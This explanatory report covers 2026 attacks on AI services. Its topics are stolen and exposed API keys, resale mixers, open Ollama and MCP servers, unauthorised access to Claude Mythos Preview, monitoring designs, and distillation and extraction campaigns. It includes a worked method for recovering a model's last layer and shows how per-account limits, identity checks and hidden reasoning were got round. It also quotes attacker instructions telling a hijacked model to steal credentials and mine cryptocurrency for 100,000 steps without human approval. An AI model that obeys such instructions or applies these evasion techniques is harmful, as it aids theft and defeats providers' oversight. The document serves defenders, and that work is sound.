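Some victims had published their keys on purpose. Developers often place Google API keys in the code of web pages, where anyone can read them, for uses such as maps. In February 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that these keys could also be used to access Gemini if someone had enabled its API in the same Google Cloud project. Around the same time, a Reddit user claimed that a stolen key had led to $82,314.44 in charges in two days, on an account that normally spent $180 a month. The Hacker News did not confirm that claim. Google replied that it had measures to detect and block leaked keys when someone tries to use them to access Gemini.

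Service accounts may have had a similar weakness. In *Next vector of unauthorized usage*, another post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports losing $17,000 in three hours through a service account meant only for Google Sheets. The customer says Gemini's endpoint required no role or permission and checked only that the key was genuine and that the project had the API enabled. If so, the endpoint authenticated callers without checking what they were allowed to do, and the account's narrow permissions gave no protection.

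This is one customer's diagnosis, but the numbers are plausible. At the post's rate of 104 requests a second, three hours would produce about 1.1 million requests at 1.5 cents each, close to the taxi company's average. Both reports show why other owners need to know which credentials in a project can reach a model, including ones issued years earlier for something else.

### How sellers turn stolen keys into subscriptions

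The criminals who break into companies' accounts are often different from those who sell the access. Google found one group breaking in and another running what it calls LLM Mixers, gateways that pool stolen credentials, measure each customer's use and hide where requests come from. Like PayPal's internal gateway, a mixer hides the keys from its users. If a victim revokes one key, the operator can switch to another.

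A mixer called Jet Night sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night could profit at that price only by using stolen keys. The service left one victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, which supports this view because paying that bill itself would have taken a month's fees from about 16,000 subscribers. Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel, which probably happened because victims had noticed the theft and revoked their keys.

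Other sellers hid inside the victim's systems. One registered an internet address that resembled the name of an internal machine at the victim company, and used it to route the company's AI access to newapi.pro, a resale service. Another set up public proxies in the compromised cloud account and offered several companies' models under the brand D1337-KAIROS, as TechRadar reports.

Underground prices can be far below Jet Night's. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, summarising the Financial Times, reports discounts of up to 97% on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. But the average price of AI accounts on underground forums had more than doubled during 2026, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese article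 on Google's September report. Collier said that criminals pay little for a private person's account but will pay for a company's.

Some cheap accounts are newly registered rather than stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes automated systems that register accounts in bulk and exploit free trials. The provider bears the cost of these accounts, and no customer has a key to revoke. Buyers also get anonymity, which is useful to people planning attacks and anyone collecting a model's answers for distillation.

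### Servers that answer anyone

Many people run freely downloadable models on their own machines. Ollama, a popular program for this, asks for no password but by default accepts requests only from the same computer. That is reasonable until the owner opens the program to the network to reach the model from another device. If the machine is also reachable from the internet, strangers can use the model too, and the owner sees no error or warning because the program is working normally.

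Attackers can find these servers easily. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) explains that most AI tools accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so one scanning program can look for all of them. The targets include self-hosted models, hurriedly built test systems and gateways that hold a company's paid keys. An open gateway combines both forms of LLMjacking, because a stranger can use it to spend the owner's money at a commercial provider without seeing the key.

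Symantec, a security company, measured interest in unprotected AI services with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as one. During monitoring in 2026, it logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from visitors looking for model endpoints, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. The total is therefore a better measure of how many people were looking for open models than of how many used them.

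One visitor mistook the honeypot for a real model and sent it complete instructions for an attack. The instructions told the model to scan for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The attackers would have used someone else's model to plan the break-ins and avoided the account ban that a commercial provider might impose. The honeypot did not carry out the instructions, so it recorded what the attackers intended but not whether their method worked.

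Pillar Security ran a similar decoy for 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026 and recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 875 a day. It traced some to an operation it called Bizarre Bazaar, which it describes as the first publicly documented LLMjacking marketplace with a name and an identified operator. The operation found exposed systems, checked that they responded, and then resold access to them under the name silver.inc.

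By the end of January, according to Techzine, 60% of the traffic came from a different group's campaign to find servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Such a server may be able to read files, query databases or run commands, so leaving it open can expose far more than a model. The 60% figure covers traffic at one set of decoys and does not measure how common open MCP servers are.

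Scans of the whole internet give a better idea of how many servers are exposed. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that about 175,000 addresses in 130 countries had responded as Ollama servers over 293 days. The number open on any one day was lower. The figure counts addresses rather than owners, so a home internet connection whose address changes can appear twice. Some of the servers may have been decoys. The count also leaves out servers running programs other than Ollama. A response to a scan does not show whether anyone has misused the server.

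### Stealing hardware to run a different model

An intruder with enough control over a cloud account can rent machines in the victim's name and run any model on them. Mandiant investigated a case of this kind from April 2026, and ITmedia describes it in most detail:

1. A developer accidentally exposed a GitHub access token, and the intruder used it to enter the organisation's Google Cloud account.
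2. The intruder enabled Google's Gemini Enterprise service and started high-performance machines.
3. They installed their own AI software, changed the firewall and made the software reachable from the internet.
4. They created a service account with the Editor role and copied its key out, so that they could return if the organisation cancelled the original token.
5. They searched the organisation's data for more keys and passwords.
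6. They asked Google's automated quota system for more graphics processors and ran several large machines at the victim's expense.

Google Cloud warns about the danger in the fourth step, which is that an Editor can create keys for service accounts. Cancelling the exposed token would still have left the intruder with a working credential of their own. A quota also gives little protection if the intruder can request a higher one, as in the last step.

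Spies have done something similar for secrecy as well as savings. Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, installed open-weight models, which anyone can download, in cloud accounts it had broken into. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) notes that this kept the group's prompts away from commercial providers' monitoring. Anthropic or OpenAI can ban a customer who asks for help with an attack, but neither sees requests to a model that runs entirely on the victim's machines. Only the victim or the cloud company that rents out the machines can notice them.

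This is harder because the group usually targets academic, medical and military research organisations in North America, which already use a lot of computing. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that some of the group's earlier intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year. Ticong advises security teams to trace every unexplained machine to an approved project and a named user. They should also revoke the intruder's sessions and credentials before deleting the machines, since an intruder who still has access can start new ones.

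Companies can detect unauthorized use by checking their cloud bills. In June 2026 a logistics group in Singapore found a rented machine whose size made its cost stand out in the billing figures, along with keys and service accounts that nobody had requested, according to Blackpanda, the security firm the group called in. The group's own staff stopped the machine and revoked the credentials the same morning. The group had hundreds of cloud projects, and a smaller machine might have gone unnoticed.

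### Which control blocks which step

No single control would have stopped all of these attacks. Each control blocks one step, and the 2026 cases show how intruders can get around it.

| Step | Control that blocks it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key in public code | Secret scanning | Malware can read keys on a developer's own computer |
| Keep using or selling the key | Short-lived credentials | An intruder with administrator rights can create new ones |
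| Run the most expensive models | Keys limited by model | An administrator key can lift the limit |
| Connect from outside | Network limits | The intruder can set up a proxy inside the victim's cloud |
| Switch on unused services | Alerts on newly enabled models | Nobody may read the alert at night |
| Run up a large bill | Spending caps | The cap may rise automatically or act late |

Secret scanning automatically searches code for anything that looks like a credential, ideally before a developer publishes the code. It would have helped against the group that collected keys from GitHub, but it doesn't help against malware such as LUMMAC.V2, which copies the settings files of AI tools from developers' computers, where keys often sit in readable text. Short-lived credentials work better against such malware, and they would be nearly useless to a mixer, whose customers expect access for a month.

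Network limits are the most important protection for open servers. A firewall that admits only the owner's machines stops strangers before they reach the model, even if the serving program has no password. For rented models, a key's owner can often restrict it to certain internet addresses. A key copied from a public repository then won't work from any other address, but an intruder already inside the company's cloud can still use it.

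Any company that does not use AI services should prioritise the alert on newly enabled models, because it has no ordinary use that could set off a false alarm. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. The records needed for this alert usually exist already. According to the security firm Red Canary, cloud companies mostly log management events, such as changes to an account's settings, by default, while customers have to switch on logs of data events. A company can also log the prompts themselves, which helps investigators learn what the thief was doing, but it must then protect those logs too.

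### What a daily cap saves and what it costs

Suppose the online shop with the support chatbot rents its model and normally spends $50 a day. A thief gets the chatbot's key and uses it as fast as the taxi company's attacker did. That attack cost $13,946 in 90 minutes, or about $155 a minute. The thief starts at 01:05, and an engineer revokes the key six hours later.

Without a cap, the loss is 360 × $155, or about $55,800. With a daily cap *C*, it is roughly *C* + *rd*, where *r* is the thief's spending per minute and *d* is the number of minutes the provider takes to notice that the account has reached the cap and block further spending. The table uses delays of zero or ten minutes and leaves out the shop's own small spending that night.

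| Daily cap | Thief reaches it at | Loss with no delay | Loss with a ten-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | $55,800 | $55,800 |
| $2,000 | 01:18 | $2,000 | $3,550 |
| $200 | 01:06 | $200 | $1,750 |

Either cap prevents more than nine-tenths of the loss, but it also stops the chatbot, because the provider cannot tell the shop's requests from the thief's. Customers would have no chatbot for nearly six hours, until the engineer replaced the key and raised the cap. They might not do much better without a cap. If the thief's requests hit the provider's rate limits, as a third of those at the taxi company apparently did, some of the customers' requests would fail too.

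A tight cap can also cause an outage without any theft. On a sale day with six times the usual traffic, the shop would need $300 worth of answers. The $200 cap would block the last third of them, probably in the evening, while the $2,000 cap would block none. With a ten-minute delay, the looser cap costs the shop only $1,800 more per theft. For a shop that depends on its chatbot, that may be worth paying to avoid failures on its busiest days.

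A cap also needs an alert and someone who acts on it. If the shop left the stolen key active and the $2,000 cap reset every midnight, the thief could spend $2,000 a day, and after 28 days the loss would equal that of the single uncapped night. The shop can limit the damage further by giving each program its own key and, where the provider allows it, its own cap. A thief who stole the test environment's key would then exhaust only the test budget, and the chatbot would keep running.

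Customers can easily mistake other settings for a spending cap. Tom's Hardware reported that a Google Cloud customer named Davies, who had forgotten about a public API key, was left with a bill of about US$18,000 after an attacker sent 60,000 requests. Davies had a budget alert set at about US$7, but it could only send a warning. The account also had a $2,000 limit, but when spending passed $1,000 during the attack, Google automatically moved the account to a higher tier, which raised the limit to at least $20,000. Davies was already talking to Google's support staff when 15,000 Australian dollars of the charges came through.

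## The Claude Mythos Preview access incident of April 2026

In April 2026 a small online group used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general sale, unlike the models used to run up those bills. It was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. The group got in through the systems of a company that worked for Anthropic. They sent the model requests and read its answers, but did not take its weights.

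### How the group got in

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model for defensive work. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the model had in testing found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. The 12 launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations also received access.

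Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of outsiders had been using the model since the day it was announced. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members hunted for information about unreleased models. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source, and the group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the access was real, but the account of how the group got it rests mostly on the source's word.

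The person said the group had used a worker's access at one of Anthropic's contractors, along with search tools that security researchers commonly use. In the passage Slashdot reprinted under the same headline, the worker appears to be Bloomberg's source. If so, the main witness knew the events first-hand but had a reason to make them sound harmless.

The group still had to find the model, and they guessed its online location from how Anthropic had named those of earlier models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) traces their knowledge of that pattern to a breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the thieves took about four terabytes of data from Mercor and got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a different group had compromised.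 The new model's name was public by 7 April, so guessing the location on the first day may not have been difficult.

The group said they avoided cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder reports that they built simple websites and that Bloomberg's source also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Tom's Hardware says they chose harmless tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them.

### What Anthropic confirmed

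Anthropic confirmed much less. A spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* describes this as a system reserved for outside vendors, a small number of whom help Anthropic develop its models. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The claim about other unreleased models could still be true, because the same environment may have contained them.

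The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its report. A week later, on 28 April, California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC) issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), which records that Anthropic had reported revoking the access and had no other access control concerns. If the group got in on 7 April, they had the model for two to three weeks. The bulletin's figure of three unauthorised users comes from public reporting. The bulletin also dates the model's launch a week late, so its details need some caution.

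Kyars (2026) argues on a personal blog that the guess mattered less than the vendor environment letting the contractor's account use the guessed address. A well-designed system would have refused the request even though the address was right. This reconstruction fits the published facts, but Kyars worked from press reports, not Anthropic's logs.

### Questions for a review of contractor access

A permission can cover a whole environment or a named model. If it covers the environment, an engineer who adds a new model there also gives every existing account access to it, perhaps without realising. If it covers only a named model, a new model has no users until someone approves them individually. The April reports fit the first arrangement better, since a worker whom Anthropic had approved for Mythos would presumably have known where to find it.

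A reviewer could settle the question by sending one harmless request from each vendor account to each model. With 200 accounts and 15 models, that is 3,000 requests, which a script can send in an afternoon. Any answer to an account with no recorded approval for that model is a finding. Hiding a model's name does not replace this check. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that OpenAI mistakenly exposed a menu of internal models for a short time, and that developers tried an unreleased one before it disappeared. If the report is right, those developers' accounts could already use the model, which had only been hidden from them.

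The reviewer would also ask who removes a contractor's access. The vendor knows when a worker leaves or changes projects, but the provider controls access to the model. Unless the vendor reports each change promptly or the permission expires automatically, the account stays open. The Next Web describes the worker in the April incident as still employed at the contractor, so removing access when workers left would not have been enough. Anthropic would also have had to recheck existing accounts when it added a more dangerous model.

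Vendors also make it harder to know who is using an account. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that people might seek jobs at the company under false identities to reach its secrets, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A provider can check its own recruits for this, but it relies on vendors to check theirs. Even a worker whose identity is genuine can sign in and let friends use the session. A second authentication factor does not prevent this, because the worker supplies it willingly.

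A third question is whether ordinary-looking use by an unlisted person would raise an alert. People building websites would probably not have triggered an alarm that scans the text of requests for attacks. A simpler alarm would check each account that calls the restricted model against the list of approved accounts. Only about 50 organisations were on the list at launch, so a single request from any other account would have been suspicious. This check works only if the logs identify individuals. If all of a vendor's workers share one service account, the provider sees only the vendor's name on each request.

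Olejnik, a security researcher quoted in Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models. The article concludes that the company was not watching closely enough. This is plausible because Anthropic's first statement mentioned a report rather than an alert from its own monitoring, but the company may have already noticed the access without saying so.

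Anthropic's monitoring worked better in a later intrusion, which became public in October 2026. Cathedral, a new US company, broke into Anthropic's internal network under a programme that rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*, a Turkish report, includes Anthropic's statement that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic closed the access the same day. Cathedral had reached sales, personnel and IT systems, but not users' conversations with Claude. Security researchers blamed a basic weakness involving third-party software, so, as in April, the access came through something Anthropic had obtained from another company.

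### Programmes for vetted users

Project Glasswing is a trusted-access programme, in which a provider withholds a model from the public but gives access to users it has vetted. Anthropic vets organisations, and each organisation must decide which of its employees may use the model, protect their credentials and revoke their access when they leave. Anthropic can cut off a partner that does this badly, but it cannot easily tell whether the person using the model is the one the partner approved.

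OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits more people. According to Value the Markets, Anthropic judged Mythos too capable to distribute widely, while OpenAI preferred wider access for properly verified defenders. As the number of users grows, the provider depends more on checking applicants' identities and monitoring what they do afterwards. Both programmes check users more thoroughly than providers check ordinary API customers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its customer verification varies by sales channel, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users.

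The case for such programmes is that defenders get time to repair their software before attackers have a similar tool. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla would have had to find those flaws some other way if Anthropic had kept the model to itself, and a general release would have allowed attackers to start searching on the same day.

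David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, objected that too many people already had access. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number was probably in the thousands across the 40 or so companies, and that each addition made a leak more likely. If each of *n* organisations independently has a probability *p* of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, the chance is about 40% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance is about 5% for 50 organisations and 18% for 200.

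Those are the sizes of Glasswing before and after its expansion in June 2026. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the new members, which Anthropic did not name, came from 15 countries and from industries including power, healthcare and communications. Some produce code that many other programs use, so finding a flaw in it can protect people far outside the programme. A small nonprofit and a large bank will not have the same *p*, so the weakest member's *p* may be far from the average.

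The formula also leaves out the route the group used. According to every published account, they got in through an Anthropic contractor, not a Glasswing partner, so stricter vetting of partners would not have kept them out. Cal-CSIC similarly counts preview environments and vendor portals among the risks of sharing such models.

Anthropic could at least revoke the group's access, but a few weeks with a model that finds flaws overnight may be enough for a skilled attacker. Lindner went further, saying that if a random Discord group could get into Mythos, China must already have done so. That is a guess about a more capable intruder, and the April case is not evidence that it happened. Tech Brew (2026) made the less speculative criticism that the group had access to the model before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency.

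### Detecting misuse without keeping records

A provider needs records to notice an outsider or an attack in progress, but many customers do not want it to keep any. Banks, law firms and hospitals send models confidential material, and some operate under rules about who may see it. They often ask for zero data retention, under which the provider analyses each prompt and answer as it passes and then discards both.

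Some misuse can only be detected by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each version has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, there is a 78% chance that at least one of 300 will. A filter that checks each request separately would refuse nearly all of them, but only a filter with access to earlier requests could detect that one person was trying the same thing 300 times. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many requests that look harmless separately.

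Anthropic initially required prompts and answers for Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, starting on 9 June 2026. The requirement covered the more widely available Claude Fable 5 and applied even to customers who had zero data retention on other models. Anthropic employees could not read these records by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open conversations through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system had flagged one, and a log that they could not alter recorded each time they did so. Anthropic deleted the records after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them.

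Customers objected that this rule made the most capable models hard to use with sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). The rule may also have cost Anthropic sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, mentions it among the reasons revenue growth fell to 45% in the third quarter, a slow rate for the company.

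On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that separates the storage of records from the search for misuse:

1. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
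3. Any warning goes to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversation.

Customers can choose whether to store the records themselves, hold the keys and exclude Anthropic's reviewers, but The Stack points out that they cannot refuse the monitoring. OpenAI had announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Willing describes it as a way to monitor for safety without retaining prompts and answers.

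Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank whose employee has lost a key, because the bank wants to know and can act quickly. But it also gives the customer more of the work, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that security managers must now staff the alert queue. The arrangement is weaker if the person misusing the model also reads the alerts, or can persuade a colleague to ignore them. An attacker who uses stolen accounts at several companies would also leave part of the evidence in each company's storage, which could make the campaign harder to detect.

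Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. By Anthropic's reasoning, slow misuse in those accounts would be harder to detect in the meantime.

Even the finished system might have missed the Discord group. Its members were building websites, and the worker had apparently shared the access willingly, so there may have been no dangerous request or stolen credential to detect. Checking the account against a list of approved users would have required only a record of which account called which model, not the conversations themselves.

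## Copying a model through its own interface

A list of approved users doesn't stop one of them from saving the model's answers to train a competing model. Each request passes the provider's checks, and the training the provider objects to happens later, on the user's machines.

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Google Cloud sells tools for this. A student learns almost nothing from a single answer about a faulty program, but a million such answers can make it much better at programming.

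### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Together the companies made more than 16 million exchanges (each a question and its answer). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

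Most of the questions were about programming and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces scores that a student model can learn from. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

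Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported similar copying 11 days earlier, in a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google noticed the campaign in real time. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, not only in China. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by September some campaigns against Google's models exceeded 100 million prompts and covered text, images, audio and video. That is a thousand times the February figure, but the two numbers describe different campaigns, and Google may also have become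 better at linking accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) names seven Chinese companies: the original three plus Alibaba, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, an average of about 1.6 million a day.

### Why a limit on each account misses a campaign

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account. Anthropic's February report doesn't give the length of the campaigns, but a programmer who uses Claude every day could reach 670 exchanges in a few weeks. The September report gives enough detail to work out daily averages for four campaigns.

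| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

A limit of 1,000 requests a day per account would not have stopped an average account in any of these campaigns. A limit of 100 would have slowed Zhipu and Alibaba until they added accounts, but would not have affected Moonshot or Xiaomi. Because the limit applies to each account, a reseller with 20,000 accounts could still collect 2 million answers a day under the stricter limit, two-thirds of Alibaba's peak.

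The stricter limit would also hurt honest customers. A coding assistant sends a new request each time it reads a file or runs a test, so one programmer might use up 100 requests in an afternoon. Rate limits stop a single account from copying at full speed and raise the copier's costs by forcing it to buy more accounts, but a provider has to look at many accounts together to notice a campaign.

### Answers collected from other people's questions

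A copier can use other people's questions. According to Anthropic, in the Moonshot campaign listed in the table, the company secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Because the requests came from real people with real tasks, their wording would not have revealed the campaign.

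Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with some customers who used outside programming tools. Neither group of customers had any apparent way of knowing. One engineer using Kimi exposed live credentials belonging to several large Chinese companies, and those credentials reached a US provider the companies had never chosen.

Resellers also keep copies of conversations and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A company that buys transcripts never contacts the provider, so the provider has no account to ban. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers buying transcripts harder to stop than direct collection.

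### Calculating the last layer exactly

Distillation produces a new model that behaves somewhat like the original but has different weights and can have a different architecture. In exact extraction, an outsider calculates some of the original model's weights from its outputs, without breaking into the storage that holds them.

To choose the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. It first condenses the text *x* into a list of *d* numbers, *h*(*x*), where *d* is the hidden width. The last layer is a matrix *W* with one row per token, and the scores are *W*·*h*(*x*). A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while *d* is usually a few thousand.

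Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of two, where the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three texts might give these results:

| Text | *h*(*x*), which the outsider cannot see | Scores, which the outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3, 2, −5) |

The scores for C are exactly twice those for A minus those for B. Four unrelated numbers would almost never fit that pattern. The scores for every further text will also be some combination of those for A and B, because the model computes all four scores from only two numbers. The outsider counts the lists that are not combinations of earlier ones, and the count stops at two, which is the hidden width. With a real model it might stop at 4,096. Rounding blurs the result slightly, but the stopping point remains clear if the scores are precise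 enough.

The outsider can also use these lists to recover the last layer. Putting the scores for A and B side by side makes a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This is *WM*, where *M* is an unknown 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are *h*(A) and *h*(B). If the outsider represents C as (2, −1), this matrix gives the right scores for C. In general (*WM*)(*M*⁻¹*h*) = *Wh*, so the outsider cannot tell from the scores which version the model stores. This is called recovering *W* up to a change of basis.

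In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) copied parts of commercial models through their interfaces. The models' endpoints reported probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but some also let customers raise or lower any token's score. The researchers combined these features to reconstruct full lists of scores. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and confirmed hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found GPT-3.5 Turbo's width but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

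OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI, for example, stopped customers' adjustments from affecting the probabilities it reported. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), they showed that a model's outputs also lie on a many-dimensional ellipse, which can identify the model that produced them. They could calculate the ellipse for small models but judged this impractical for models of commercial size.

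None of these methods recovers the layers below the last one. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose design is public, the last layer holds about 1.05 billion of the 70 billion weights, or 1.5%, which is not enough to run the model. A rival who wants a working product gains far more from distillation, which closing the 2024 loophole did not prevent.

### What each defence costs

Identity checks make new accounts more expensive to obtain. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research programmes and start-ups, the types fraudsters had exploited most. Its systems can also require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and ban those that fail. Honest students and small companies have to hand over documents, and someone without acceptable papers may lose access. The checks also confirm only who opened the account. Anthropic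 found no obvious links between MiniMax and its shell company, so the shell company might well have passed the checks.

Identifying related accounts addresses the weakness of limiting each account separately. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises US government advice that lists other signs, such as activity around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost immediately.

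Many honest customers look similar to accounts in a campaign to copy a model. A university laboratory may pay for 30 accounts with one card, and a company's automated service may run all night. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to a campaign, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag 4,500 fraudulent accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. Most of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers, so the provider needs human review or a further check before banning them.

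Hiding parts of the output makes the answers less useful for copying. Withholding token scores prevents exact extraction, but researchers use those scores to measure how confident a model is and whether its confidence is justified. Providers also hide most of a model's reasoning, the working it writes before an answer, because a model trained to copy it can learn more from a worked solution than from the result alone. Claude returns a summary of its reasoning, with a coded reference to the full version so that a conversation can continue. Developers trying to find out why an answer was wrong can read only the summary.

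That reference turned out to work as a credential. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved references from one session and presented them in another, where they got Claude to write out the full reasoning. WhatsApp's attestation reports had a similar weakness, since an attacker could at first have reused them in a different connection. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing what comes before the reasoning in a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal it. This also stops honest developers with new accounts from editing those earlier turns.

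Providers also look for repeated patterns in queries. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is unremarkable on its own but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Safety researchers and benchmark authors are especially likely to trigger such a detector, because they also send thousands of similar questions on one subject to measure a model's abilities. Anthropic blocks requests and bans accounts only when it is confident that they belong to a copying campaign or other unauthorised use.

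Secretly altering answers is the most troubling defence for honest users. Google says it can degrade the performance of a student model trained on its outputs. The US agencies recommend subtle changes for suspected campaigns, such as inconsistent style or shallower reasoning, and suggest sending suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A banned customer can appeal, but a researcher silently moved to a weaker model would publish wrong measurements, and a paying company would get worse work without knowing why. The method may also fail against the best-equipped copiers, since the agencies say that some check answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

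### Replies and government action

None of the three companies that Anthropic named in February had commented when TechInformed published its account. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter that Reuters obtained. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. In the newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list three months later.

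The White House had addressed the matter on 23 April in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the memo accused actors based mainly in China of running these campaigns. According to ASIS International, the government planned to share information with US companies, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare called these measures underwhelming. Two months after the memo, Anthropic alleged in a letter that a larger campaign had begun within weeks of it.

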